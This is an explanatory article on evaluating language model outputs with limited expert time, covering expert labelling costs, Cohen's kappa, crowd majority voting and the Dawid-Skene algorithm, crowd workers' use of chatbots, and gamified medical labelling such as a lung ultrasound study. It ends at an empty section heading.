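# Scalable human evaluation of language model outputs with limited expert labour

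## Expert review and why it does not scale

In human evaluation of a language model, people read and judge what the model writes. Almost anyone can judge casual conversation, but judging an answer about drug interactions or a tenancy dispute takes training that few people have. Those experts charge for their time, while the model writes its answers at almost no cost. Scalable evaluation methods assess many answers using a small amount of expert time. They range from pooling the opinions of non-experts to correcting an automated grader with a few expert judgements.

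An *output* is one answer, or one turn of a conversation, from a language model. A *label* is a recorded judgement on an output, and a *rater* is a person who gives labels. A label may be a verdict, such as correct or wrong, or a score, often based on a *rubric* (a written list of criteria). It may also be a *pairwise comparison*, in which the rater sees two answers side by side and chooses the better one. Comparing is often easier than scoring because the rater need not decide what a 4 out of 5 means, but the chosen answer may still be bad.

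An *expert label* comes from someone professionally qualified in the subject of the output, and in *full expert review* such people label every output. To measure how accurate a cheaper label is, evaluators compare it with a *reference label*, which they treat as correct. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems in robots recognise and respond to risk, two experts scored each response separately and then resolved their disagreements. Their consensus became the reference for several *LLM judges*, which are language models that label the outputs of other models.

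### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The *agreement rate* is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters when one label is much more common than the other, since two people who mark nearly everything correct will agree most of the time whatever their skill. Cohen's kappa allows for this. Suppose two physicians each label the same 100 answers:

| | Physician B: correct | Physician B: wrong |
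|---|---|---|
| Physician A: correct | 85 | 5 |
| Physician A: wrong | 5 | 5 |

Kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the proportion of matching labels and p_e is the proportion expected to match by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here p_o is 0.90. Each physician marks 90% of the answers correct and 10% wrong, so p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Kappa is much lower than the 90% agreement rate because the physicians often disagreed about which answers were wrong. At least one of them marked 15 answers wrong, but both marked only 5 of those wrong.

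Kappa has several versions. Randolph's assumes that raters choosing by chance would use every label equally often, so p_e is 0.5 with two labels, and the same table gives a kappa of 0.80. Two published kappas are comparable only if their formulas and mixes of labels are similar.

### The price of reading everything

A physician who earns $150 an hour might need 20 minutes to read, check and label one answer from a health chatbot, so each label would cost $50. Reviewing 10,000 answers would cost $500,000 and take about 3,300 hours, close to two years of full-time work for one person. A second opinion on every answer would double the cost and the time.

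These prices are illustrative, and real ones vary enormously. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) paid six physicians $25 an hour through a freelance platform to rate 300 answers to patients' questions. The answers were short, and a physician took about four minutes to rate each one, or less than $2 a label. The time rose to nearly eight minutes when the physicians rated six sentences of an answer one by one. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) needed far more labour, because business professionals graded long answers from six models to 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe. Two evaluators graded each set of six answers, each spending around five hours on a set, for a total of more than 4,000 hours.

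Pay varies as much as time. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which a job-listing site compiles from public job boards, covers the four weeks to 4 December 2026. For medicine and nursing roles, it gives a median advertised rate of $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible, two platforms that recruit for AI companies. For law, the range is $20 to $141. These are advertised rates rather than wages received, and some of the spread arises because platforms hire in different countries. Physicians' own reports of 34 such jobs, collected in Mozibox's *What Doctors Are Earning to Train Medical AI*, have a median of $170 and range from $50 to $420. Scarce specialties can cost more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400.

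The buyer also pays the intermediary. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Mercor, a large supplier of expert labour to AI companies, pays 60–70% of its gross revenue to contractors. At that ratio, a buyer pays $214 to $250 an hour for a physician who earns $150, and $710,000 to $830,000 for the full review of 10,000 answers.

The market for expert labour is still large. Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. In May, two of the company's engineers had put the figure at over $2 million a day (Brazeal and Shimozawa, *When you go from $2 million a month*, 2026). Mercor advertises average earnings of more than $95 an hour, so $4 million would buy about 42,000 hours of work a day. Only some of those hours belong to physicians, and contractors also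 write questions and scenarios. Even so, a well-funded laboratory could find 3,300 expert hours once. It could not easily find them again for every new version of the model, or for every day of use. If the chatbot gave 10,000 answers a day, full review at $50 a label would cost about $180 million a year.

### What the labels are for

Whether an evaluation needs all 10,000 labels depends on its purpose. The common purposes are estimating a rate or a ranking, labelling every output correctly, and gathering data to train a model or an automated judge.

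Estimating an error rate requires only a small sample of expert labels. Suppose the company draws 400 of the 10,000 answers at random and the physician finds 40 of them wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 13%. The labels cost $20,000 and take about 133 hours. The width of the interval depends almost entirely on the number of labels, so 400 labels would give a nearly equally precise estimate if the chatbot had given a million answers.

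A small set of questions can also be enough to rank models reliably, provided the models are far enough apart. Arnal and colleagues took random subsets of their 413 questions and tested the difference between each model and the one ranked just below it. With 100 questions, the median p-value was at or below 0.01 for every such pair, and they judged 150 questions more than enough. Half of the subsets can have p-values above the median, so 100 is a little optimistic for the closest pairs. The closest two models differed by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and models closer than that would need more questions.

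Suppose the company wants to correct the wrong answers, or to warn the patients who received them. The 400 labels have identified 40 wrong answers. About 960 more are probably among the 9,600 that nobody has read, and the 10% estimate, however precise, doesn't identify them. The work of finding them grows in proportion to the number of outputs, unless cheaper raters or a model can label the rest well enough.

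Training a judge requires yet another selection of answers. If only one answer in 200 is wrong, a random sample of 400 will contain about two wrong answers. That is enough to show that errors are rare, but a judge can learn very little from two examples. A better training set would contain many more wrong answers than a random sample, so its share of wrong answers could not be used to estimate the chatbot's error rate.

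### Experts disagree

These calculations all treat the physician's label as correct. A second physician might have found 30 wrong answers in the same 400, or 60, and having the first physician read more answers would not reveal the disagreement. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 transcripts and 50 responses. Their agreement (kappa) was fairly high, at 0.71 on one set and 0.68 on the other, but one expert was consistently stricter than the other two.

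A rater's strictness affects the ranking of models less than it affects a measured rate, because a strict rater tends to mark every model down. When Arnal and colleagues recomputed their results using only the ten harshest evaluators and then only the ten most lenient, the order of the models barely changed, although the harshest group's ratings did not clearly separate the top two.

Expert ratings also depend on the question asked. Bologna and colleagues had physicians rate both whole answers and single sentences. For whole answers, agreement (Randolph's kappa) was 0.74 on medical correctness and 0.71 on relevance, but only 0.24 on whether the answer communicated risks, which requires a physician to think of what the answer left out. Rating sentence by sentence raised agreement on correctness to about 0.9 but cut agreement on relevance to about 0.3. It also raised the correctness score of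 answers written by doctors from 0.78 to 0.99 out of 1. Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians rating whole answers had marked the doctors down for brevity, since the models' answers were longer. If so, the 0.78 was a poor measure of correctness, even though it came from qualified physicians.

Experts agree even less on questions that have no factual answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from weaker ones, using experienced researchers' preferences as the reference labels. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by a language model. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers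 in the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for preferences the researcher held with strong confidence but 49% across all confidence levels, so discussion alone did not improve agreement.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals to which a confident researcher had given scores at least two points apart on the five-point scale, and capped how often any one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate human agreement at 77%. The estimate is partly simulated, because often no other single researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from the two researchers who had not discussed it with the first, and counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures describe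 pairs selected for a clear winner, and experts would agree less often when choosing between two ordinary proposals. The best model matched the reference labels on 60% of the pairs.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More care would remove these disagreements. It would probably not remove the 21% in which the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and might not remove the 23% in which they had different expectations about, for instance, how well a technique would generalise. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that reading and discussion together took only about ten minutes per proposal. The published timings confirm this, so researchers may agree more than these figures suggest if they have a few hours.

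Disagreement between experts also makes it harder to assess any substitute for them. An LLM judge can agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other, so agreement between experts is not a general limit on how closely a judge can track their consensus, although *FUSE* treats it as one. In *InsightPro* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, three experts who scored 72 ideas correlated with one another at 0.57, and an LLM judge correlated with them at 0.59. The gap was wider in *EuroExec*, where Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.34 and 0.43 for two human evaluators and between 0.47 and 0.51 for an LLM judge and one human. Each expert's score mixes a view that colleagues share with quirks that they do not, so a judge with fewer quirks can come closer to an expert than another expert does. A judge that agrees closely with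 experts can still give inaccurate scores. Arnal and colleagues found that their judge rated the best model at 4.54 where the humans gave 4.14, and the worst at 2.72 where they gave 3.04.

### How health studies use their experts

Most expert evaluations of chatbots in medicine are small. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies and found that most had people judge 100 outputs or fewer. Studies of clinical decision support, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, had a median of two evaluators and 22 outputs. If a physician found 2 of 22 answers wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 29%. Only 41 of the 142 studies stated that the evaluators did not know whether a person or a model had written the text.

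A later review, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), covers 71 studies. Of these, 22 used one or two evaluators, 25 used three to five, and 21 used six or more; the other three did not describe their panels clearly. In 51 studies, every evaluator was a clinician from a single specialty. Most studies used rating scales, typically with five points, or rubrics that the researchers had devised for that study. The same term could mean different things in different studies; "usefulness" was closer to relevance in one and to completeness or clarity in another. The limitation that the studies reported most often was the subjectivity of their evaluators.

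Few of these studies report enough for a reader to judge how serious that subjectivity is. Tam and colleagues found that five of 142 studies used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between raters, and three used the intraclass correlation, a comparable measure for numerical scores. Bologna and colleagues looked at 14 expert evaluations of medical answers and found that only four reported any measure of agreement.

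## Pooling the judgements of non-experts

An evaluator who would pay a physician $50 to label an answer could instead pay nine people without medical training to label it, and take the majority verdict. At $15 an hour and four minutes per label, the nine labels would cost $9. A *crowd* is a group of raters who lack the relevant qualification and whose labels the evaluator combines. How close the crowd comes to the physician depends on how often each rater is right and on whether the raters make the same mistakes.

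### When a majority beats its members

The case for crowds goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each rater is right more often than wrong, and that raters err independently, so that one rater's mistake on an output makes another's no more likely. Suppose nine raters each label 70% of outputs correctly. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are, which has probability

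Σ C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k) = 0.901, summed over k = 5 to 9.

If nine raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90.1% of the time. With 21 such raters, it would be right 97.4% of the time. Voting also magnifies error when raters are wrong more often than right. If each rater were right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine would be right 26.7% of the time.

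An average accuracy of 70% does not guarantee the better result, because some outputs are harder to judge than others. Suppose raters average 70% because they are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the outputs but only 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those answers contain errors that sound plausible to anyone without medical training. The majority of nine raters is then right on 98.0% of the easy outputs and 9.9% of the hard ones, or 80.4% overall. If raters were instead 70% accurate on every output and made independent errors, a majority of three would be right 78.4% of the time and a majority of five 83.7%. Adding raters to the original example barely helps. The majority's accuracy never reaches 81%, and in a very large crowd it settles at 80%, with every easy output judged correctly and every hard one incorrectly. The argument for crowds therefore holds only if raters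 can also judge the particular question in front of them.

Even a weak correlation between raters' errors can greatly reduce the gain from voting. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies pairs of language models that check the same claims. It gives the chance that both models accept a false claim as p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The same formula applies to people. Two independent raters who each err 30% of the time would both err on 9% of outputs. In the example with hard outputs, they both err on 13%, so ρ is only 0.19, yet voting gains about half as much as it would with independent raters. Real crowds can also gain less than independent raters would. In a fact-checking study, voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, whereas even three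 independent raters with 75.1% accuracy would have reached 84.5%.

A crowd sometimes agrees on the wrong answer. In *Assessing the difficulty of annotating medical data in crowdworking*, Rother, Niemann and colleagues (2021) gave 29 non-experts, most of them computer science students, ten facts about a person, such as age, alcohol consumption and cholesterol, and asked whether that person was more like someone with fatty liver disease or someone without it. At least three quarters of the participants chose correctly on 12 of the 30 cases, and at least three quarters chose wrongly on 10. All 29 agreed on six cases and were wrong on four of those. Their confidence was also a poor guide, since they were right 52% of the time when they felt certain and 47% when they did not. Three experts, including a physician who did not know which disease was at issue, scored about the same, so the ten facts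 were probably too little for anyone to judge from, though the participants' agreement gave no sign of this.

Shared errors also bias estimates of an average. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and the crowd accepts half of the wrong answers and all of the correct ones. The crowd will then put the error rate at 5%. Labelling more answers would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the estimate.

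### Weighting votes by skill

A simple majority vote counts careless and careful raters equally. If raters err independently and the evaluator knows each rater's accuracy a, the best rule weights each vote by log(a / (1 − a)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one rater of the first kind outvotes five of the second. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, and a vote from a rater who is usually wrong counts as evidence for the opposite label.

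Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) used a fuller version of this rule in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, with separate error rates for each true label, so it can account for a rater who catches most wrong answers but also rejects many good ones. Compared with simple voting, it raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points when they judged which of two events came first. They estimated the workers' error rates from 95% of the examples and tested the weights on the other 5%. An evaluator with few expert labels would know much less about each worker, and might gain less.

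Evaluators usually measure workers' skill with *check items*, outputs with known reference labels that are mixed in unmarked among the rest. Zhai, Lingren and colleagues (2013), in *Web 2.0-Based Crowdsourcing for High-Quality Gold Standard Development*, had online workers highlight drug names in announcements of clinical trials. Check items made up 20% of the material, and the platform excluded workers who got fewer than half of them exactly right. A lower threshold made the labels worse, and a higher one left too few workers to finish the job. Five workers labelled each passage. Measured against the reference, their combined labels had an F-measure of 0.87 for drug names and 0.73 for types of drug, where 1 would mean that the workers found every name and marked nothing else. The best earlier crowd had scored 0.68 on names.

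After Zhai and colleagues removed the weak workers, a simple vote combined the labels better than the other methods they tried. However, the reference labels came from two trained graduates rather than clinicians, and spotting a drug's name takes less medical knowledge than judging advice about it.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Check items require reference labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without any, using only the labels that the raters gave. They had in mind patient records, where entries contain mistakes and the true answer may never become available. Applied to a chatbot's answers, the method works as follows:

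1. Guess the labels, usually by taking the majority verdict on each output.
2. Treat those guesses as true and estimate an error table for each rater: how often the rater marks correct answers as correct, and wrong answers as wrong. Estimate the overall share of wrong answers too.
3. Use the tables to re-estimate the probability of each label for every output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

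*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the calculation in step 3. The probability that output i has true label k is proportional to πₖ × ∏ₘ θₘ(zᵢₘ, k). Here πₖ is the estimated share of outputs with true label k, zᵢₘ is the label that rater m gave output i, and θₘ(zᵢₘ, k) is the estimated probability that rater m gives that label when the true label is k.

Suppose step 2 has produced the following tables for three raters, and has put the share of wrong answers at 20%:

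| Rater | Marks correct answers as correct | Marks wrong answers as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% |
| B | 70% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 60% |

Rater A marks an answer wrong, while B and C mark it correct. The product for "wrong" is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288, and the product for "correct" is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.0168. Dividing 0.0288 by the sum of both products gives a 63% probability that the answer is wrong, so A's judgement outweighs the other two. In the next round, this answer counts as 0.63 of a wrong answer and 0.37 of a correct one, which raises the estimate of A's skill and lowers the estimates for B and C.

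The method shares an assumption with the jury theorem. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the model treats raters' labels as independent of one another once the true label is fixed. Persuasive errors violate this assumption. If eight of nine similar raters accept a wrong answer, the algorithm will usually label the answer correct and lower its estimate of the ninth rater's accuracy, though that rater may have been the only one to know better. In the example with hard outputs, the algorithm would estimate from a large crowd that each rater is right 78% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, because it would count agreement with the majority's mistakes as accuracy.

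Further calculation on the same votes cannot fix this. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that reversing every inferred label, and swapping the raters' error rates to match, fits the votes equally well. The evaluator has to assume which set of labels is correct, usually by supposing that raters do better than chance. If raters do worse than chance on a group of outputs, their votes look the same as those of good raters on outputs with the opposite labels.

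The algorithm can also be far too confident. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two sets of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, using 3 to 20 labels per conversation. It assigned more than 99% probability to a single label for 92% of the conversations in one set and 98% in the other, although the raters were much more divided than that. The model allows only one true label per conversation, even though people may reasonably disagree about whether a conversation is safe.

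Some extensions account for how difficult each output is to judge. One of them, GLAD, sets the probability that a rater is right at 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is the easiness of the output. As β falls towards zero, every rater's accuracy approaches chance. If an output misleads most raters, β would have to be negative, which would make the most capable raters the most likely to be wrong. Usually, though, a few knowledgeable raters judge such an output correctly and the rest outvote them.

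Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no expert. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that anyone who accepts both must be wrong about one. In their illustration, two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they accept the true claim as well. The contradictions expose these 6 shared errors but not the other 4, where both models consistently chose the false claim over the true one. An evaluator could put the same pairs to people, but would probably miss common misconceptions, which people tend to hold consistently.

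### Crowds and experts on the same text

Early results suggested that a few non-experts could together match an expert. Snow and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to collect ten labels per item on five kinds of text question. In one task, workers rated the emotions in 100 news headlines. On average, the pooled ratings of four workers agreed with a panel of experts as well as a single expert's ratings did. The number needed varied by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but even ten were not enough for fear. All 7,000 emotion labels cost $2.

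In 2008, when non-expert workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority of ten was right 89.7% of the time, close to the 91% and 96% agreement reported between experts. In another task, they voted nine to one against an expert label that wrongly identified "the Egyptian president" as the head of a company. More recently, in a study of TikTok, the crowd majority matched an expert on 88.3% of items. However, fluent machine-written text can be harder to judge than the 2008 tasks, which needed only ordinary reading and mostly used texts that people had written for other people to understand.

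Crowd workers and professional translators can rank the same translations differently. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had both groups rate ten sets of translations on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, two of the ten sets were by human translators. The professionals ranked these two first and second, at 4.34 and 4.29, with the best machine at 4.03. The crowd ranked a machine first and one of the human translators seventh, and its ten averages all lay between 4.83 and 5.11.

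For English to German, one human translator deliberately paraphrased as much as possible. Professionals ranked this version above every machine translation, while the crowd ranked it fifth, below two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to rate. The crowd gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three. Each crowd average still covered more than 1,400 segments, enough for most random mistakes to cancel out, but averaging does not remove a shared preference for literal translation.

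Freitag and colleagues also had professionals mark and classify the errors in each segment, up to a maximum of five. The ranking from these error counts correlated negatively with the official Chinese-to-English ranking from that year's WMT, an annual translation competition. The official ranking relied on crowd workers who compared each translation with a human one instead of the Chinese original, so the disagreement may be due as much to the procedure as to the raters.

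The first crowd experiments on chatbot answers found a similar weakness with facts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways that varied in length, language errors and factual errors, then edited the answers by hand where necessary. They collected 5,280 pairwise comparisons from 377 crowd workers, who had near-perfect approval records on the platform and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Twenty raters with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged 200 of the same pairs. Wu and Aji call these raters experts, though they were not selected for knowledge of the subject.

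Their results are Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict how often one player will beat another. Among answers of about 100 words, the crowd gave correct ones a rating of 1091 and ones with several major factual errors 1025. That gap implies crowd workers would prefer the correct answer about 59% of the time, if a tie counts as half. The better-educated raters' scores were 1162 and 892, which implies 83%. Ignoring ties, a majority of nine independent crowd workers would choose correctly about 71% of the time, still less often than one better-educated rater. The crowd also rated the 100-word answers with major errors above correct answers half as long, which scored 970. Some of the errors required no expertise to notice, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

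### Which qualities a crowd can judge

One remedy is to ask a crowd only about qualities it can judge for itself, such as whether an answer is clear. Laypeople are better judges than experts of whether laypeople can follow an answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, divided the rating this way. They put 30 patient questions to three chatbots and had five physicians and ten laypeople rate all 90 answers. The physicians rated medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, among other things, while the laypeople rated how actionable, understandable and trustworthy each answer seemed. Neither set of ratings can replace the other, because an answer can seem trustworthy and still be dangerous.

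Raters do not always distinguish between such qualities, even when asked about each one separately. In a second round by Wu and Aji, raters scored accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The crowd's accuracy scores were 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found the same problem with summaries when it compared median crowd ratings with expert ratings of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowd barely distinguished between these criteria. On consistency, which concerns whether a summary is faithful to its source, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.35 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The open model Gemma 3 scored 0.65. The crowd's ratings were more evenly spread, so part of its low score may come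 from how it used the scale, but taking the median of several workers' ratings clearly did not reproduce expert judgement.

Most people have given and received emotional support, but that may not be enough for them to judge it as experts do. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how three communication experts, a crowd and several language models answered 21 questions about 200 conversations in which a person responded to an account of a personal problem. The experts agreed well on whether a reply contained something visible, such as practical advice (a median kappa of 0.77), and poorly on whether it conveyed an interpretation of the other person's feelings (0.29). The crowd had only a weak tendency to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with one another (a correlation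 of 0.17). The tendency was stronger for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.67). The replies came from people, so the results might differ for a chatbot's more uniform style.

Weak agreement within a crowd is a less serious problem than a shared bias. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support users' control over their own decisions, 468 workers rated 900 assistant responses, with about five ratings per response. A typical worker agreed with the average of the others at an alpha of only 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the workers' average at 0.58. If the workers' differences were mostly random, averaging would have removed much of the noise. The study had no expert ratings, so it cannot show whether the average was right. When the researchers read the disagreements, they tended to side with o3 and suggested that the workers lacked knowledge or time.

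### Raters who ask a chatbot

A crowd worker paid by the task can save time by pasting the question into a chatbot and submitting its answer. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers asked to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky et al., 2023), estimated a rate of around 30% among workers given no instructions about using models. Asking workers not to use models and making them harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

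These figures are three years old and concern writing. The rate for labelling could be higher or lower. Labelling takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers have less to gain from using a chatbot, but a click leaves no text for a classifier to check for chatbot use.

The effect on independence is easier to work out. Suppose some of the nine independent raters, who are each right 70% of the time, instead copy the verdicts of one chatbot that is also right 70% of the time. If three raters copy it, the majority's accuracy falls from 90.1% to 81.8%, and if four do, it falls to 74.9%. If five do, the majority always matches the chatbot, so its accuracy is 70% and the evaluator pays nine people for the chatbot's verdict. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, three raters who copy it raise the majority's accuracy to 93.2%, but with five it is only 90%.

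That opinion may be least reliable where it is most needed. If raters consult the model that wrote the answer, or a similar one, that model may repeat the error they were supposed to catch. Using different chatbots would help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. Copying would also make automated judges look better than they are, because some of the measured agreement between a judge and the crowd would be agreement between two models.

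Raters can lose their independence by reading a model's verdict, even if they don't copy it. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases in which an LLM judge had disagreed with them. After seeing the judge's reasons, they could keep their own label, switch to the judge's, or accept the judge's as a matter of opinion. They switched significantly more often when the topic was only near their speciality than when it was within it. Crowd workers, who know less than these experts, would probably defer even more often.

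Ordinary check items are a weak defence against workers who use chatbots, because a good chatbot will answer them correctly. An evaluator could instead choose check items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong. Workers who repeatedly give the chatbots' wrong answers would then stand out, though some may have made the same mistakes unaided.

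## Annotation as a game

Crowd workers who earn a fixed fee per label have little incentive to label carefully. *Gamified annotation* gives them one by turning labelling into a contest with points, a leaderboard and often prizes. The contest motivates people to take part and do well, check items measure each player's skill, and the organiser pools the best players' answers, usually by majority vote. Only the motivation requires a game, since an ordinary crowd platform can also test its workers and drop the weak ones, as Zhai and colleagues did with drug names. An evaluator deciding whether to build a game therefore needs to know which of these parts makes the labels accurate.

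In a game, players earn points only on check items, whose labels the organiser already knows. Since players cannot tell which items those are, their best strategy is to take care over all of them. This works only if the check items look like the others. The check items must also be about as hard as the others for the scores to be a fair guide to a player's other answers.

### The lung ultrasound study

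Centaur Labs, a company in Boston, runs DiagnosUs, a free iPhone app on which people compete to label medical data. MIT News' *Gamifying medical data labeling to advance AI* traces the app to the doctoral research of its founder, Erik Duhaime. He found that medical students, as a group, could classify skin lesions more accurately than dermatologists if he kept testing the students on known cases and ignored those who did badly. About half of the app's users are medical students, and most of the others are doctors, nurses and other medical professionals.

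Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, tested the app on 2,384 short ultrasound clips from 203 emergency patients. Players had to say whether a clip showed B-lines, which are bright streaks that indicate congestion in the lungs, and whether any B-lines were discrete or confluent (merged into a thicker band). The study labels images rather than text. It worked as follows:

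1. Six ultrasound experts each labelled 393 of the clips, and their majority verdict became the reference label. Of these clips, 195 were for training players and 198 for testing the crowd.
2. Players saw clips in random order. After each training clip, the app showed them the reference label. After a test clip, it only thanked them.
3. The other 1,991 clips started without labels. Once one verdict led by three votes among the good players, or 15 of them had voted, the leading verdict became the clip's label, and the clip joined those on which players received feedback.
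4. A player's score was the share of correct answers on the last 50 clips with feedback. An answer counted towards the crowd's verdict only if the player's score was at least 80% at that moment.

Over eight days, 426 players gave 99,238 answers. About a third of the answers, from 114 players, passed the 80% threshold. The prizes totalled $1,100, or roughly one cent per answer, and nobody won more than $25.

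The table shows how often the crowd's verdict and the average expert matched the reference label on the test clips.

| Reference label | Clips | Crowd | Average expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Discrete B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Confluent B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All | 198 | 87.9% | 85.0% |

The overall difference of 2.9 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). However, the comparison favours the experts, because each expert's vote helped decide the reference label. When Duggan and colleagues compared each expert with the majority of the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8% while the crowd scored 87.4%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

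Other features of the study favour the crowd. Most of the test clips showed no B-lines, so a player who gave that answer every time would have scored 70%. The crowd did worst on discrete B-lines, the subtle finding. If the three kinds of clip had been equally common, the crowd would have scored 76.1% and the average expert 78.2%. The crowd would still have led, by 76.9% to 71.2%, if answers were scored against the majority of the other five experts. Players had also practised on clips labelled by the same six experts, and could have picked up those experts' habits in borderline cases. The study also compares many players with one expert at a time, and a panel of experts would probably beat its average member too.

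The game saved money only in comparison with having all six experts label every clip, which would have cost about $9,200. It cost roughly $1,860, including $1,100 in prizes and about five hours of expert time for the training labels, but excluding the company's own costs. The experts took about 15 seconds per clip, so one expert paid $150 an hour could have labelled all 2,384 in about ten hours for $1,530. A game saves more when experts take longer to label each item, as with a long chatbot answer, but the players then take longer too.

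### Which part produces the accuracy

Duggan and colleagues did not run a version without prizes or without the 80% threshold, so the study cannot cleanly separate the effects of each part, but the players' progress gives some indication. With prizes, practice and feedback, the average player improved but levelled off at 80–81% after about 75 test clips, still below the average expert. The players whose answers counted levelled off at about the same point, so most of the remaining gain, from 81% to 88%, must have come from combining answers.

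Seven answers from players above the threshold were enough to nearly match the crowd's best result. Seven independent players who were each right 81% of the time would have reached at least 97%, so the players must have shared many errors. Of the crowd's 24 mistakes, 18 were on clips with discrete B-lines. Some may not have been mistakes, because the experts also disagreed more on the clips the crowd got wrong. Where at least 80% of the players agreed, the crowd matched the reference 96% of the time.

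In a second study, *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-Line Segmentation*, Jin, Duggan and colleagues (2023) relied even more on selection. They had 214 players draw B-lines on still images in two contests with prize pools of $100 each. For each of the 200 test images, they combined only the five drawings from the players with the highest scores at the time. The combined drawings scored 0.755 for overlap with the expert consensus, where 1 is a perfect match, while single experts scored 0.643. Three of the researchers worked for Centaur Labs, and two of them held shares in it.

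Duhaime got his result on skin lesions by measuring and pooling before the app existed. These studies suggest that measurement and pooling produce most of the accuracy, while the game supplies enough willing players to choose from. Choosing people by score can also find skilled annotators who lack specialist credentials. In 2021, about 50 epilepsy specialists, each with more than ten years' experience, competed on DiagnosUs at a conference to classify recordings of brain activity. According to MIT News, two medical students in Ghana beat all of them, and the best specialist came ninth.

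However, the players are not representative of the public. In the ultrasound study, 45% of players reported medical experience, and they gave 65% of the answers that counted. Many use the app to study, which helps explain why they play for such small prizes. A similar game for evaluating answers about tenancy law would need players who want to practise judging them, perhaps law students.

### Games that judge text

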